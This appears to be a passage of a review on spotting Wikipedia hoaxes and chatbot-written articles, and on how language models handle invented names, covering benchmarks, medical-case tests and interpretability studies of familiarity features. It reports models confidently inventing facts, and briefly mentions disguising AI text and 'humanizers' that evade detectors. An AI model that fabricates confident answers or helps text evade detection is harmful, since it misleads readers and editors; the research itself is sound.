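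The difference may reflect the models' memory of particular pages more than an ability to judge plausibility. Their training data almost certainly included Wikipedia, with many of the genuine articles, but editors had deleted most of the hoaxes years earlier. Models predict a text more easily if they were trained on it. Testing them on genuine articles written after their training cutoffs would settle the question, because they could not have been trained on those either.

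Perplexity also measures how improbable the wording is under a language model, and true statements can be improbable. Most raters took the genuine article "Țițeica" for a hoax, and a model would probably assign its title a low probability too.

A hoax written by a chatbot causes the opposite problem, because it will tend to have low perplexity, which Hoaxpedia's averages would associate with a genuine article. Binoculars, a program for detecting machine-written text, relies on this tendency. It divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity by a similar measure of how well one model predicts another's output, and a low result suggests that a machine wrote the text.

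### Asking larger models directly

The researchers also gave the same four models Wikipedia's definition of a hoax and asked them to label articles from the text alone. They reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hoaxes and the F1 for genuine articles, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. The best score was 0.59, from the larger Llama 2 with a few labelled examples in its instructions. With two genuine articles per hoax, tossing a coin would score about 0.49. Llama 3 8B scored between 0.33 and 0.40, no better than a program that always answered "genuine".

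Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, raised the best macro-F1 to 0.83 when there was one hoax for every two genuine articles. With one hoax for every 100 genuine articles, all four models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. A program that called all 9,640 test articles genuine would be right about 99% of the time but would score 0.50. The researchers checked the answers and found that the models were calling every article genuine.

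This was probably a fault in the training, not a limit on what larger models can learn. The researchers penalized mistakes on the rare hoaxes more heavily when training the nine smaller classifiers, but not when training the larger models, which could keep the penalty low by labeling every article genuine. This is partly why RoBERTa-large beat models roughly twenty times its size.

The larger models date from 2023 and 2024 and the nine classifiers from several years earlier, so all these scores are a poor guide to the far more capable models of late 2026. Rerunning the test on a current model would not be enough, because many of the 311 hoaxes are on Wikipedia's public list and newspapers have covered the famous ones. A recent model might have been trained on text that identifies Jar'Edo Wens as a hoax. A fair test needs fabricated articles that nobody has publicly exposed.

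### The edit-timeline classifier

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke report better results from an article's edit history than from its text. Their timeline classifier had F1 scores of 0.88, 0.83 and 0.80 at the three ratios, compared with 0.84, 0.81 and 0.79 for RoBERTa-large. The lead is narrow, and the two methods were not tested on the same hoaxes, because edit histories survived for only 164 of the 311.

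The larger problem is that the classifier relies partly on the burst of edits around the deletion debate, and the method may have revealed even more about which articles were hoaxes. It treated each calendar month in which anyone edited an article as a word, so an edit history became a string of months such as "03-2012". Edits to a hoax stop when an administrator deletes it, while people keep editing genuine articles. A classifier could therefore do very well just by learning that articles with no recent edits are hoaxes.

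Neither clue exists on the day someone creates an article, when its history contains a single month. A fairer test would cut off each hoax's history just before the first complaint and each genuine article's history at the same age. The quiet middle period the researchers found in hoaxes might still help, but the published scores don't show how much.

### When convincing prose costs nothing

Hoaxpedia consists largely of hoaxes written by hand, but anyone can now produce an article in good encyclopedic style in seconds. The OECD's *AI-Powered Halupedia Generates Fabricated Encyclopedia Entries, Raising Misinformation Risks* (2026) describes a website that invents entries on demand. The OECD classed it as a hazard rather than an incident because there was no report of actual harm.

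Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that about half of new online articles since early 2025 were written mainly by machines. Graphite based the estimate on a sample of 55,400 English-language pages.

The measured share on Wikipedia is much lower. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran Binoculars and a commercial detector, GPTZero, on 2,909 English articles that users created in August 2024. Both detectors were set to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was using language models to write. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles. Subtracting the 1% leaves 4.4%, which is a lower bound because detectors also miss machine-written text.

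Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles. If their flags had been unrelated, they would both have flagged about five. They also flagged some older articles, but never the same one, so a flag from both is fairly good evidence that a machine wrote the text.

Wiki Education, which trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, got a similar figure with a detector called Pangram. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022, or 6%. None of the 178 predated the launch of ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the effect of language models at about 1% in certain categories of Wikipedia article.

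### Machine-written does not mean false

Detectors of machine-written text do not detect hoaxes. Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight promoted a business or something similar, and eight pushed a political point of view. Three were translations, and some of the others were well-sourced articles on subjects such as fungi or snake breeds, written by people who seemed to know the subject.

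One of the promotional articles came close to being a hoax. It described an estate in the United Kingdom that was for sale and had supposedly had notable residents. A moderator found that every reference link was dead except one to the town council, which did not mention the estate. One link was labeled "fictional".

The flagged articles also had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles overall, and about a fifth as many links for their length. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar shortage of links in hoaxes. A checker who looked for poorly linked pages in 2024 would therefore have found both articles on invented subjects and chatbot-written articles on real ones.

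In one case the edit history revealed more than the text. One user created five of the 45 articles, all on contentious moments in Albanian history. Less than an hour before creating an article about an uprising, the user changed the recorded outcome of a related conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory". Editors later removed the articles and banned the user for running several accounts.

### A field guide to chatbot prose

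Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup began work in December 2023. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder, said in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that they had noticed unnatural writing in articles and reproduced it with ChatGPT, which gave them catchphrases to look for.

Their list has grown into Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. One typical sign is inflated importance, as when an article on Catalonia's statistics office describes its founding as "a pivotal moment". According to the guide, models favour what is statistically likely, so they tend to replace an unusual fact, such as that somebody invented the first train-coupling device, with general praise that would fit almost anyone. WikiProject AI Cleanup warns of absurd results, such as articles that praise the fertile farmland of a village in an arid mountain range.

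The guide advises editors not to rely too much on detectors or on their own judgement. It cites research in which heavy users of language models identified machine-written articles about 90% of the time, while others did only slightly better than chance. It says that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. That would be true if machines had written half the pages, but if they had written 5%, about two in three tags would be wrong.

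A public list of signs also helps people who want to avoid them. A Fast Company (2025) article with tips on disguising AI writing praised the guide for being so specific. The guide warns editors that merely removing the signs can make a bad article harder to detect.

### The text of the Amberlihisar article

The article on the fortress of Amberlihisar shows the uses and limits of judging an article by its prose. In the copy on Wikipedia's list of hoaxes, the fortress "is a testament to the military might of the Ottoman Empire" and has a "rich and vibrant cultural life". Both phrases contain words from the guide. Where a historian would have given details, the article contains safe guesses, such as that construction "likely took several years".

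All of this suggests that a chatbot wrote the article, but not that the fortress is imaginary, because a chatbot would probably describe a real fortress in much the same way.

The content is more suspicious. The Russian siege supposedly lasted about six months, but it began in July 1877 and ended in February 1878, which is closer to seven. The article also has the *nizam-ı cedid* army take over from the janissaries after their abolition. A reader who knew Ottoman history could have noticed that this army ceased to exist in 1807, nineteen years before the janissaries did. Like the mention of a Maratha Empire in 1640 in the Bicholim hoax, this anachronism is a reason to doubt the article, though real articles contain mistakes too.

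The references look correct. The article cites pages 36, 39 and 42 of a Russian journal article whose stated range is pages 34 to 50. It also cites the memoirs of Kazım Karabekir, a real general who wrote a book with that title. The hoax has him standing in the ruins of the fortress in 1920, overcome with emotion, and cites page 210 for the quotation. Confirming that the book exists would have falsely reassured a checker who didn't also read that page.

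### What Wikipedia's rules count as evidence

English Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text have become much stricter since August 2025, when editors adopted speedy deletion criterion G15. One editor quoted by 404 Media argued that bogus content that takes moments to generate must be equally quick to delete. The overview page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* calls G15 Wikipedia's most important provision on AI.

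Wikipedia's speedy deletion criterion G15 covers only pages with very clear signs that nobody reviewed the machine's output. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists three such signs. One is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, and the other two concern citations. 404 Media's examples are citations of papers that don't exist and of beetle research in an article on computer science. Inflated prose alone is not enough for speedy deletion.

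A short guideline followed on 24 November 2025, and as quoted by Willison (2025), it said only that people should not use language models to create new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a much broader ban, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* links to a growing number of complaints, more than they could handle. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

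Wikipedia's guideline on large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, and separate rules govern translation from other Wikipedias. The guideline requires more than stylistic evidence to sanction anyone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

The rule on presumptive removal relies even less on the text, because it lets editors revert a known AI user's work without reading it. It applies only to edits that match the suspect ones in timing and pattern. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, anyone may restore the material but must first check it against its sources, so the creator's history in effect determines who has to do the checking.

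Newer tools look for traces of copying. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned users when they paste text that contains a major chatbot's metadata. This should catch careless people, but a hoaxer can avoid the warning by retyping the text.

### Why invented references became the most useful sign

An editor can check a reference without knowing anything about the subject. Editors may disagree about whether a paragraph sounds like a chatbot, but they can usually settle whether volume 36 of a journal contains a certain article.

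References are also hard for a hoaxer to get right, because any source for the existence of a made-up fortress must be invented, irrelevant or mistaken. Better prose doesn't solve this problem. The exception is circular sourcing. The hoax article on Alan MacMasters could cite real newspaper articles that had repeated its claims.

Early chatbots made this sign especially common because they produced references by predicting likely words, as they did all their text. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing includes a ChatGPT answer about Ohm's law that cites a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than thirty years earlier. The journal is real, but the identifying number given for the article leads to a different paper.

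A simple calculation can flag some invented references. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, helps catch errors. When you multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results, the total must be a multiple of 10. For 9780470521571, a real textbook on electric circuits, the total is 110. Nine in ten random numbers would fail this test, but so will a real ISBN with one mistyped digit.

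Most warning signs in references have innocent explanations as well:

| What the checker finds | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Several dead links in a new article | Broken copying, or pages that need a library login; unlikely if web archives have no copy either |
| An ISBN that fails the calculation | A typing mistake |
| An article number that leads to an unrelated paper | A typing mistake |
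| A very low PubMed number on an unrelated paper | A fault in Wikipedia's editing software between 2018 and 2023 |
| A book with no page number | Ordinary carelessness |

The PubMed fault put a paper on rat livers into a list of Disney television films. It may also have caused some of the hundreds of mismatched PubMed references that The Signpost's writer found, so those references are weaker evidence of machine writing than they appear.

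The main limitation is that chatbots now often cite real sources. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the 178 flagged articles. The staff expected to find many invented references, but only 7% of the articles had fake sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning the cited source was real and looked relevant but did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

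An invented reference is therefore strong evidence against an article, but finding none does little to show that the article is reliable. Confirming that each source existed would have cleared about 93% of these articles. They were not necessarily hoaxes, and some of the unsupported statements may have been true, but a hoaxer with a current chatbot could also cite real sources that don't support the text. The Amberlihisar hoax dates from January 2023, before chatbots could routinely search the web. A similar hoax today might cite real books on Ottoman fortresses that never mention it.

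Wiki Education now uses its detector, Pangram, only to decide which passages need checking. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education has no good way of knowing how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and it worries about "humanizers", programs that rewrite chatbot prose to avoid detection. When Pangram flags a passage in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the paragraph in the source that supports each claim. If the contributor can, the text may go back.

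## Language models questioned about things that do not exist

A checker can also ask a language model about an article's subject instead of examining the article itself. In 2023 someone might have asked a model whether there was a fortress called Amberlihisar at Trabzon, or how long the Russians had besieged it. The second question assumes that the fortress existed, and so does any direct answer to it. Researchers have tested models with both kinds of question using names they made up, so they knew that any confident description was false.

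### How PhantomBench invents names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made new names from 17 sets of real ones, covering medicine, science, law, events, places and creative works. For technical terms, a program joined pieces of real words, making "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term with these invented words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and works, it separated common patterns such as "Battle for" from the rarer words that make a name specific, then recombined them, producing "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

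Some of the 109,573 names were bound to be real. The researchers searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers, and discarded any that appeared even once. This removed 28% of the names, including 5,549 that each appeared more than 1,000 times. The researchers then dropped some of the names that reused the same pattern, which left 62,411.

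A name missing from Dolma may still belong to something real, so as a further check Jung and Gonen gave a Gemini model access to Google and asked it about 2,260 of the names. It judged 4.6% of them to be real. Excluding those changed the error rates by only about a third of a percentage point on average.

A more serious problem is that readers can work out what some of the names mean from the words in them. "Levamisole dermatitis" would be a skin inflammation linked to the drug levamisole, even if the phrase never appears in the corpus. A doctor might explain it that way without believing it was an established diagnosis. PhantomBench counts an explanation without any caveat as an error, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they should on questions about meaning.

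Six openly available models of modest size answered questions about all the names, and 17 others answered questions about smaller selections. None of them searched the web. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention. Admissions of ignorance, doubts about the question, requests for context and suggestions that the user meant something else counted as abstentions, and all other answers counted as errors. On a sample of 120 answers, the judge agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

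### The effect of presupposing existence

The six core models wrongly treated an invented name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was much wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the test. On technical terms, its error rate rose from 6.3% to 41.6%.

| Model and names | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
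|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six core models, all names | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, terms | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, events and works | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, terms | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, terms | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

One poor performer, Gemma 3 12B, raises the averages a good deal. The other five models have average error rates of 10.2% on existence and 22.8% on meaning, with the second still more than double the first.

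Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation, though. A question about when a term originated also assumes that the term is real, yet Llama 3.1 8B got fewer than 1% of such questions wrong, compared with 14.3% of direct questions about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates or places require a specific answer, while questions about meaning leave more room for a plausible one. The words in an invented term also hint at a meaning but seldom at a year. Questions about a term's applications, etymology or relation to other terms are similarly open-ended, and the models did worse on them than on questions about dates and places.

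People make a related mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They were focused on the number and did not notice the wrong name.

It is best to ask first, in a separate question, whether the subject exists. However, a reader who has just finished a convincing article is more likely to ask for further details, and the models did worst on those questions.

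A model can give false information even when it abstains from answering. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23 abstentions, 11 contained something false. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Mistral 7B correctly said that it was not a widely known incident. It then made up another event, a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

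### Larger, newer and specialised models

Larger models did not always make fewer errors, though a checker might expect them to recognize inventions more often because they have absorbed more facts. In the Qwen 3 family, error rates mostly fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but rose again at 32 billion. For questions about where an invented event took place or a work was set, the rates were 33% at 1.7 billion, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter version was wrong about the meaning of 51% of invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. These two models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

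Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher error rate than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight combinations of question and name type. Both belong to Google's faster and cheaper line. Jung and Gonen did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better, though the Flash results are no reason to assume so.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were good at denying that an invented term existed but did poorly on almost all the other questions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was wrong about existence only 4% of the time on its low reasoning setting, but it invented a place of origin for 73% of the terms. DeepSeek-R1 32B made up a meaning for 67% of the terms. The reasoning models also differ from the others in their makers and training data, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the errors.

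On the medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS ran out of space before finishing its answers to about three-quarters of the questions about places. Among the answers it finished, the error rate fell to 44%, so more reasoning seemed to help, but the error rate for the rest is unknown.

Specialised training lowered the error rate in one of three comparisons and raised it in the other two. Averaged over the four basic questions, MedGemma 4B, a medical model, had an error rate of 47% on invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model of the same size. BioMistral 7B, also a medical model, did worse than its general counterpart, at 76% against 67%. So did SaulLM 7B, a legal model, at 90% against 64%. A specialised model may therefore be the wrong choice for checking a suspicious medical or legal article.

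### Invented names and rare real ones

A model that abstained on every name would also have a low error rate on invented ones, so Jung and Gonen asked eight of the models about real names too, both common (at least 500 appearances in Dolma) and rare (no more than 15). Most of the models abstained more on invented names than on common ones. But the three core models that had abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, also tended to abstain more on common names, so some of their success came from abstaining more in general.

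The results for rare names matter more to anyone looking for hoaxes. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names and at 0.31 with those for common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or guessing from the parts of the name. For the median model, 9% of abstentions would have to change type for the mix for invented names to match the mix for rare names, compared with 43% for common names.

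Jung and Gonen present this as an advantage, because researchers can use invented names to study how models handle rare ones. It is a drawback for plausibility checks, because a model that treats nonexistent things and rarely mentioned things in much the same way is poor at telling them apart. However, a correlation does not prove that the abstention rates were equal.

A model's abstention is stronger evidence that a subject is invented if a real subject of that kind would have been widely discussed. Suppose a model abstains on 90% of invented names, 75% of rare real ones and 10% of common real ones. After an abstention, the odds that the subject is invented are 9 times as high if a real one would have been widely discussed, but only 1.2 times as high if it would have been obscure.

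Models also made more errors on plausible invented names, both those whose words a language model could easily predict and those that closely resembled the real names they were made from. The correlations were only about 0.2, but human raters also did badly on hoaxes with ordinary names. Hoaxers try to choose believable names, whereas PhantomBench's program could also produce unnatural ones such as "Hama Battle of Fort", so real hoaxes may well be harder for the models than these scores suggest.

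### Relations that make guessing easy

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, studied which questions lead models to invent an answer. Their test, SyntHal, has 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 kinds of fact, such as the country a landmark is in or the chief executive of a company. One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

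Their explanation starts from how a model represents names. As a model reads, it converts each name into a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single formula roughly converts the numbers for any subject into the numbers for the right answer:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers, and both stay the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues call such a relation linear. They fitted W and b to three-quarters of a set of real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and tried the formula on the remaining quarter. They scored it by how much closer the prediction came to the right answer than the subject's own numbers had been:

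linearity = average of [cos(predicted, correct) − cos(subject, correct)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the link between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the link between a company and its chief executive 0.62.

A formula that works for every subject will also produce an answer for a subject that does not exist. Lu and colleagues therefore expected models to invent more answers for linear relations, and this held in all four models they mainly studied. The correlation between a relation's linearity and the share of questions on which the model invented an answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in those models, and was 0.58 in a much larger model with 123 billion parameters.

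A simpler possible explanation is that some questions have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy. Astronomers recognise only 88 constellations, and there are about 200 countries, but there are too many possible chief executives to list. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict inventions after allowing for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they accept that they have not fully separated the two explanations. The study also covered only 15 relations, and its standard instructions told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt.

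In PhantomBench, questions about places produced fewer errors than questions about meaning. This appears to conflict with SyntHal, but the difference came mainly from technical terms, which seldom have a place. For invented events and works, the six core models made up a place about as often as a meaning (30% of the time against 31%). Some of those names also included a place, so a model could put the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" in Melbourne without any knowledge.

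The result suggests that some questions are better tests than others. If it holds beyond the 15 relations, a model's answer about which country a fortress is in is almost no evidence that the fortress exists. The model might abstain more often when asked who designed it. A confident answer would still need checking, because models also invent chief executives. One named Golan Vekstein as chief executive of Dalete Systems, a made-up company.

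### One false detail in a patient's notes

The questions in PhantomBench and SyntHal give a name without context. A false detail in an otherwise ordinary account is harder to notice, just as a hoax fact in a real article is harder to notice than a whole hoax article. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested six language models on such details. They wrote short and long versions of 300 simulated patient cases, which doctors checked. Each case included one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition.

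The made-up medical terms included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. The six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Omar said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the models often gave "confident explanations for non-existent conditions".

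These rates are higher than most of those in PhantomBench, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different models and definitions of an error. The surrounding case may still have made the task harder. A real patient's notes seldom contain imaginary tests, so a model has good reason to accept what it reads, and the request is about the patient rather than the test.

The researchers then added a one-line caution to the prompt, which cut the errors nearly in half, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025). The models must therefore have been able to question many of the details they had first accepted. Many errors remained, however, and someone who adds the warning already suspects that something may be wrong. A permanent warning would reach everyone, but it might also make a model doubt rare conditions that are real.

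The way a false claim is presented also seems to matter. In February 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a larger study of nine models and more than a million prompts. It found that models can repeat false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions (Mount Sinai, *Can Medical AI Lie?*). Similarly, a well-formatted hoax gets past a reviewer partly because it looks real.

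An error rate does not show how much harm the errors would do, as Allaf and Ozcan (2026) objected in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Their test of orthodontic advice used 100 questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. A simple error rate gives an invented citation, which mostly wastes time, the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, which may injure a patient if a clinician follows it.

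### Inviting a model to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues studied a similar remedy on factual questions that all had real answers. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with different wording and settings. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model had the knowledge but had failed to use it. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation.

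When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations. In a version that also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Many persistent confabulations had apparently lasted only because the model had not been given the option to say it didn't know.

The improvement is smaller than it looks because of how Kim and colleagues defined the groups. If a model never answered a question correctly but admitted uncertainty on even one version of it, they did not count the question as a confabulation. A user who asked only once could still receive a confident invention. Existing detection methods that rely on uncertainty also missed about half of the remaining 4%, compared with about a third of the confabulations under the original instructions.

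Someone checking whether a subject exists could apply this method by asking a model about it several times, each time telling the model that it can say it doesn't know. A single "I don't know" among ten confident descriptions is a reason to look further. Ten confident descriptions that agree are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same model.

### Internal features for known and unknown names

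Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model before it answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to break a model's internal numbers down into "features". Only a few of the many thousands of possible features are active at any moment, and some features correspond to ideas people can recognise.

The researchers asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, and found some that separated the groups for all four kinds of subject. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished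 the film *12 Angry Men* from the imaginary "20 Angry Men".

The researchers took the unknown group from Wikidata, a database of real things, so they chose the feature that responds to "20 Angry Men" because it responds to real players and songs that the model cannot describe. The feature marks a gap in the model's memory, which looks much the same whether the subject is fictional or obscure. Subjects that are too new leave the same kind of gap. When the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the features for unknown subjects were active more often than usual.

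To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the model was answering:

new internal state = old internal state + α × d

Here d is the direction that represents the feature and α is the strength of the change. When the researchers strengthened the unknown feature in the smaller model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about subjects it did not know. This change could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, the model declined to describe an imaginary player called Wilson Brown, but made up facts about him after the researchers strengthened the known feature.

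### A refusal that familiarity switches off

A 2025 article on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, described a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened one another as the model chose its next word. They gave it a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he played. It replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

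A group of "can't answer" features led the model to decline to say which sport Batkin plays. These features seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the model a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known subjects suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model said "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the features for known subjects during the question about Batkin, the model made up an answer, naming an apparently random sport.

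The default comes from later training. The article also reports that when the model was given the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without the format of a conversation, it completed the sentence with "pickleball."

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known subjects were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

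The Karpathy error resembles a hoax fact, because the subject is real and only the claim about it is false. A model's familiarity with a person like Sam Altman would therefore give little protection against a false report about him. It might even make matters worse by suppressing the caution that an unfamiliar name would trigger.

The account covers a handful of prompts in one model, and Anthropic's researchers say it is incomplete. They had to change the features far beyond their usual levels to produce interesting effects. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

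### Does the model use the signal?

Strong interventions like these can mislead, because they can change a model's behavior through a feature that the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026) tested Ferrando and colleagues' features for this problem in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They first repeated the original result on 400 questions about unknown subjects, where strengthening the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%.

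The researchers then set the feature, at a single point in the question, to a value near the top of its range on ordinary text. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it far above that range at the same point raised abstention by 12 percentage points. In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown subjects and copied the unknown feature's value from one to the other. This reproduced about 12% of the natural difference in abstention, which could also be chance.

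A model might still rely on familiarity without storing it in one feature. Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown subjects. In a Llama model, copying this signal into questions about known subjects reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown subjects eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Familiarity probably influences whether a model abstains, but not through a single mechanism.

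In some cases the signal has no useful effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, examined questions such as the capital of "Norlandia", an invented country. The model's internal state clearly distinguished invented places from real ones, but the same signal made words of refusal less likely, and a stronger tendency to copy the name prevailed. Late in processing, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the name it had just read, and removing the detection signal hardly changed this.

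Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, provides the clearest evidence that a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. He collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, chosen to cover the full range of popularity on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names of similar length. He then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last word of the question, before the model began to answer.

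The classifier's scores separated real names from invented ones in all four model families. Of the 12 models, only Gemma-4-12B had any tendency to decline to answer. Qwen3-14B confidently invented an answer to every question about little-known Polish subjects, although its internal state contained evidence that could have been used to prevent some of these inventions. A developer could read that evidence and stop the answer or start a search, but an ordinary user sees only the reply.

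Brzezinka also added or subtracted a familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, which moved its refusal rate from 24% to 100% on well-known subjects and from 73% to zero on unknown ones. Che and Li's objection applies here too, since this shows that the signal can control refusals but not that it normally does. A smaller result, obtained without interfering with the model, is more persuasive. Gemma declined to describe 7 of 42 well-known athletes, mostly the ones its internal state marked as less familiar.

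Whether a model answers thus depends on its training as much as its memory. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise people, found the same split. Some models often decline to describe little-known people, while others write a confident biography of anyone. The study therefore credited a biography only if it contained facts true of the right person. A checker should be just as strict, because a description from a model that never declines is no evidence that its subject exists.

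### Familiarity and prior mentions

A model's familiarity with a name resembles a search for earlier mentions on Wikipedia, because both depend on what people have already written and not on an examination of the thing itself. A hoax that has circulated will therefore tend to pass both checks, while something real but new will tend to fail them. By 2014 the hoax god Jar'Edo Wens had appeared in several languages and in a book, so his name could have been more familiar to a model trained on text from that year than the names of many real gods.

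| | Earlier mentions on Wikipedia | Familiarity inside a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trace | Other Wikipedia articles | Everything in the training data |
| Date of the trace | Recorded | Lost |
| Who left it | Recorded, if only as an anonymous user | Lost |
| A hoax that has circulated | Looks supported | Looks familiar |
| A real subject that is new or obscure | Looks unsupported | Looks unfamiliar |

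A familiarity signal has a serious weakness because it doesn't show when a subject was mentioned or who mentioned it. In the deleted hoaxes, the age of the first mention was more revealing than whether a mention existed, and a checker could discount mentions that the article's own author had added. A familiarity signal combines a century of newspaper reports with a joke from last year. It also doesn't distinguish belief from exposure. The name Alan MacMasters may register as familiar because the model learned that he invented the toaster or because it learned that he was a hoax.

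A model's familiarity with a subject draws on far more text than Wikipedia, but it depends on the languages of that text. In Brzezinka's study, models with extra training on Polish were much better at distinguishing popular Polish subjects from obscure ones. The correlation between familiarity and popularity was 0.28 for one of these models and 0.10 for the model it was built from, so the additional Polish text probably made the difference. The Chinese novelist who exposed Zhemao looked for her silver mine in Russian sources for the same reason, and a model trained on little Russian text would be poor at judging whether a Russian mine existed.

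Searching Wikipedia for earlier mentions of a name and asking a language model about it are not independent checks, because Wikipedia is a standard part of models' training data. If the search finds nothing and the model doesn't recognise the name, the second result partly repeats the first. Answers from several models also partly repeat one another, since their training data overlap.

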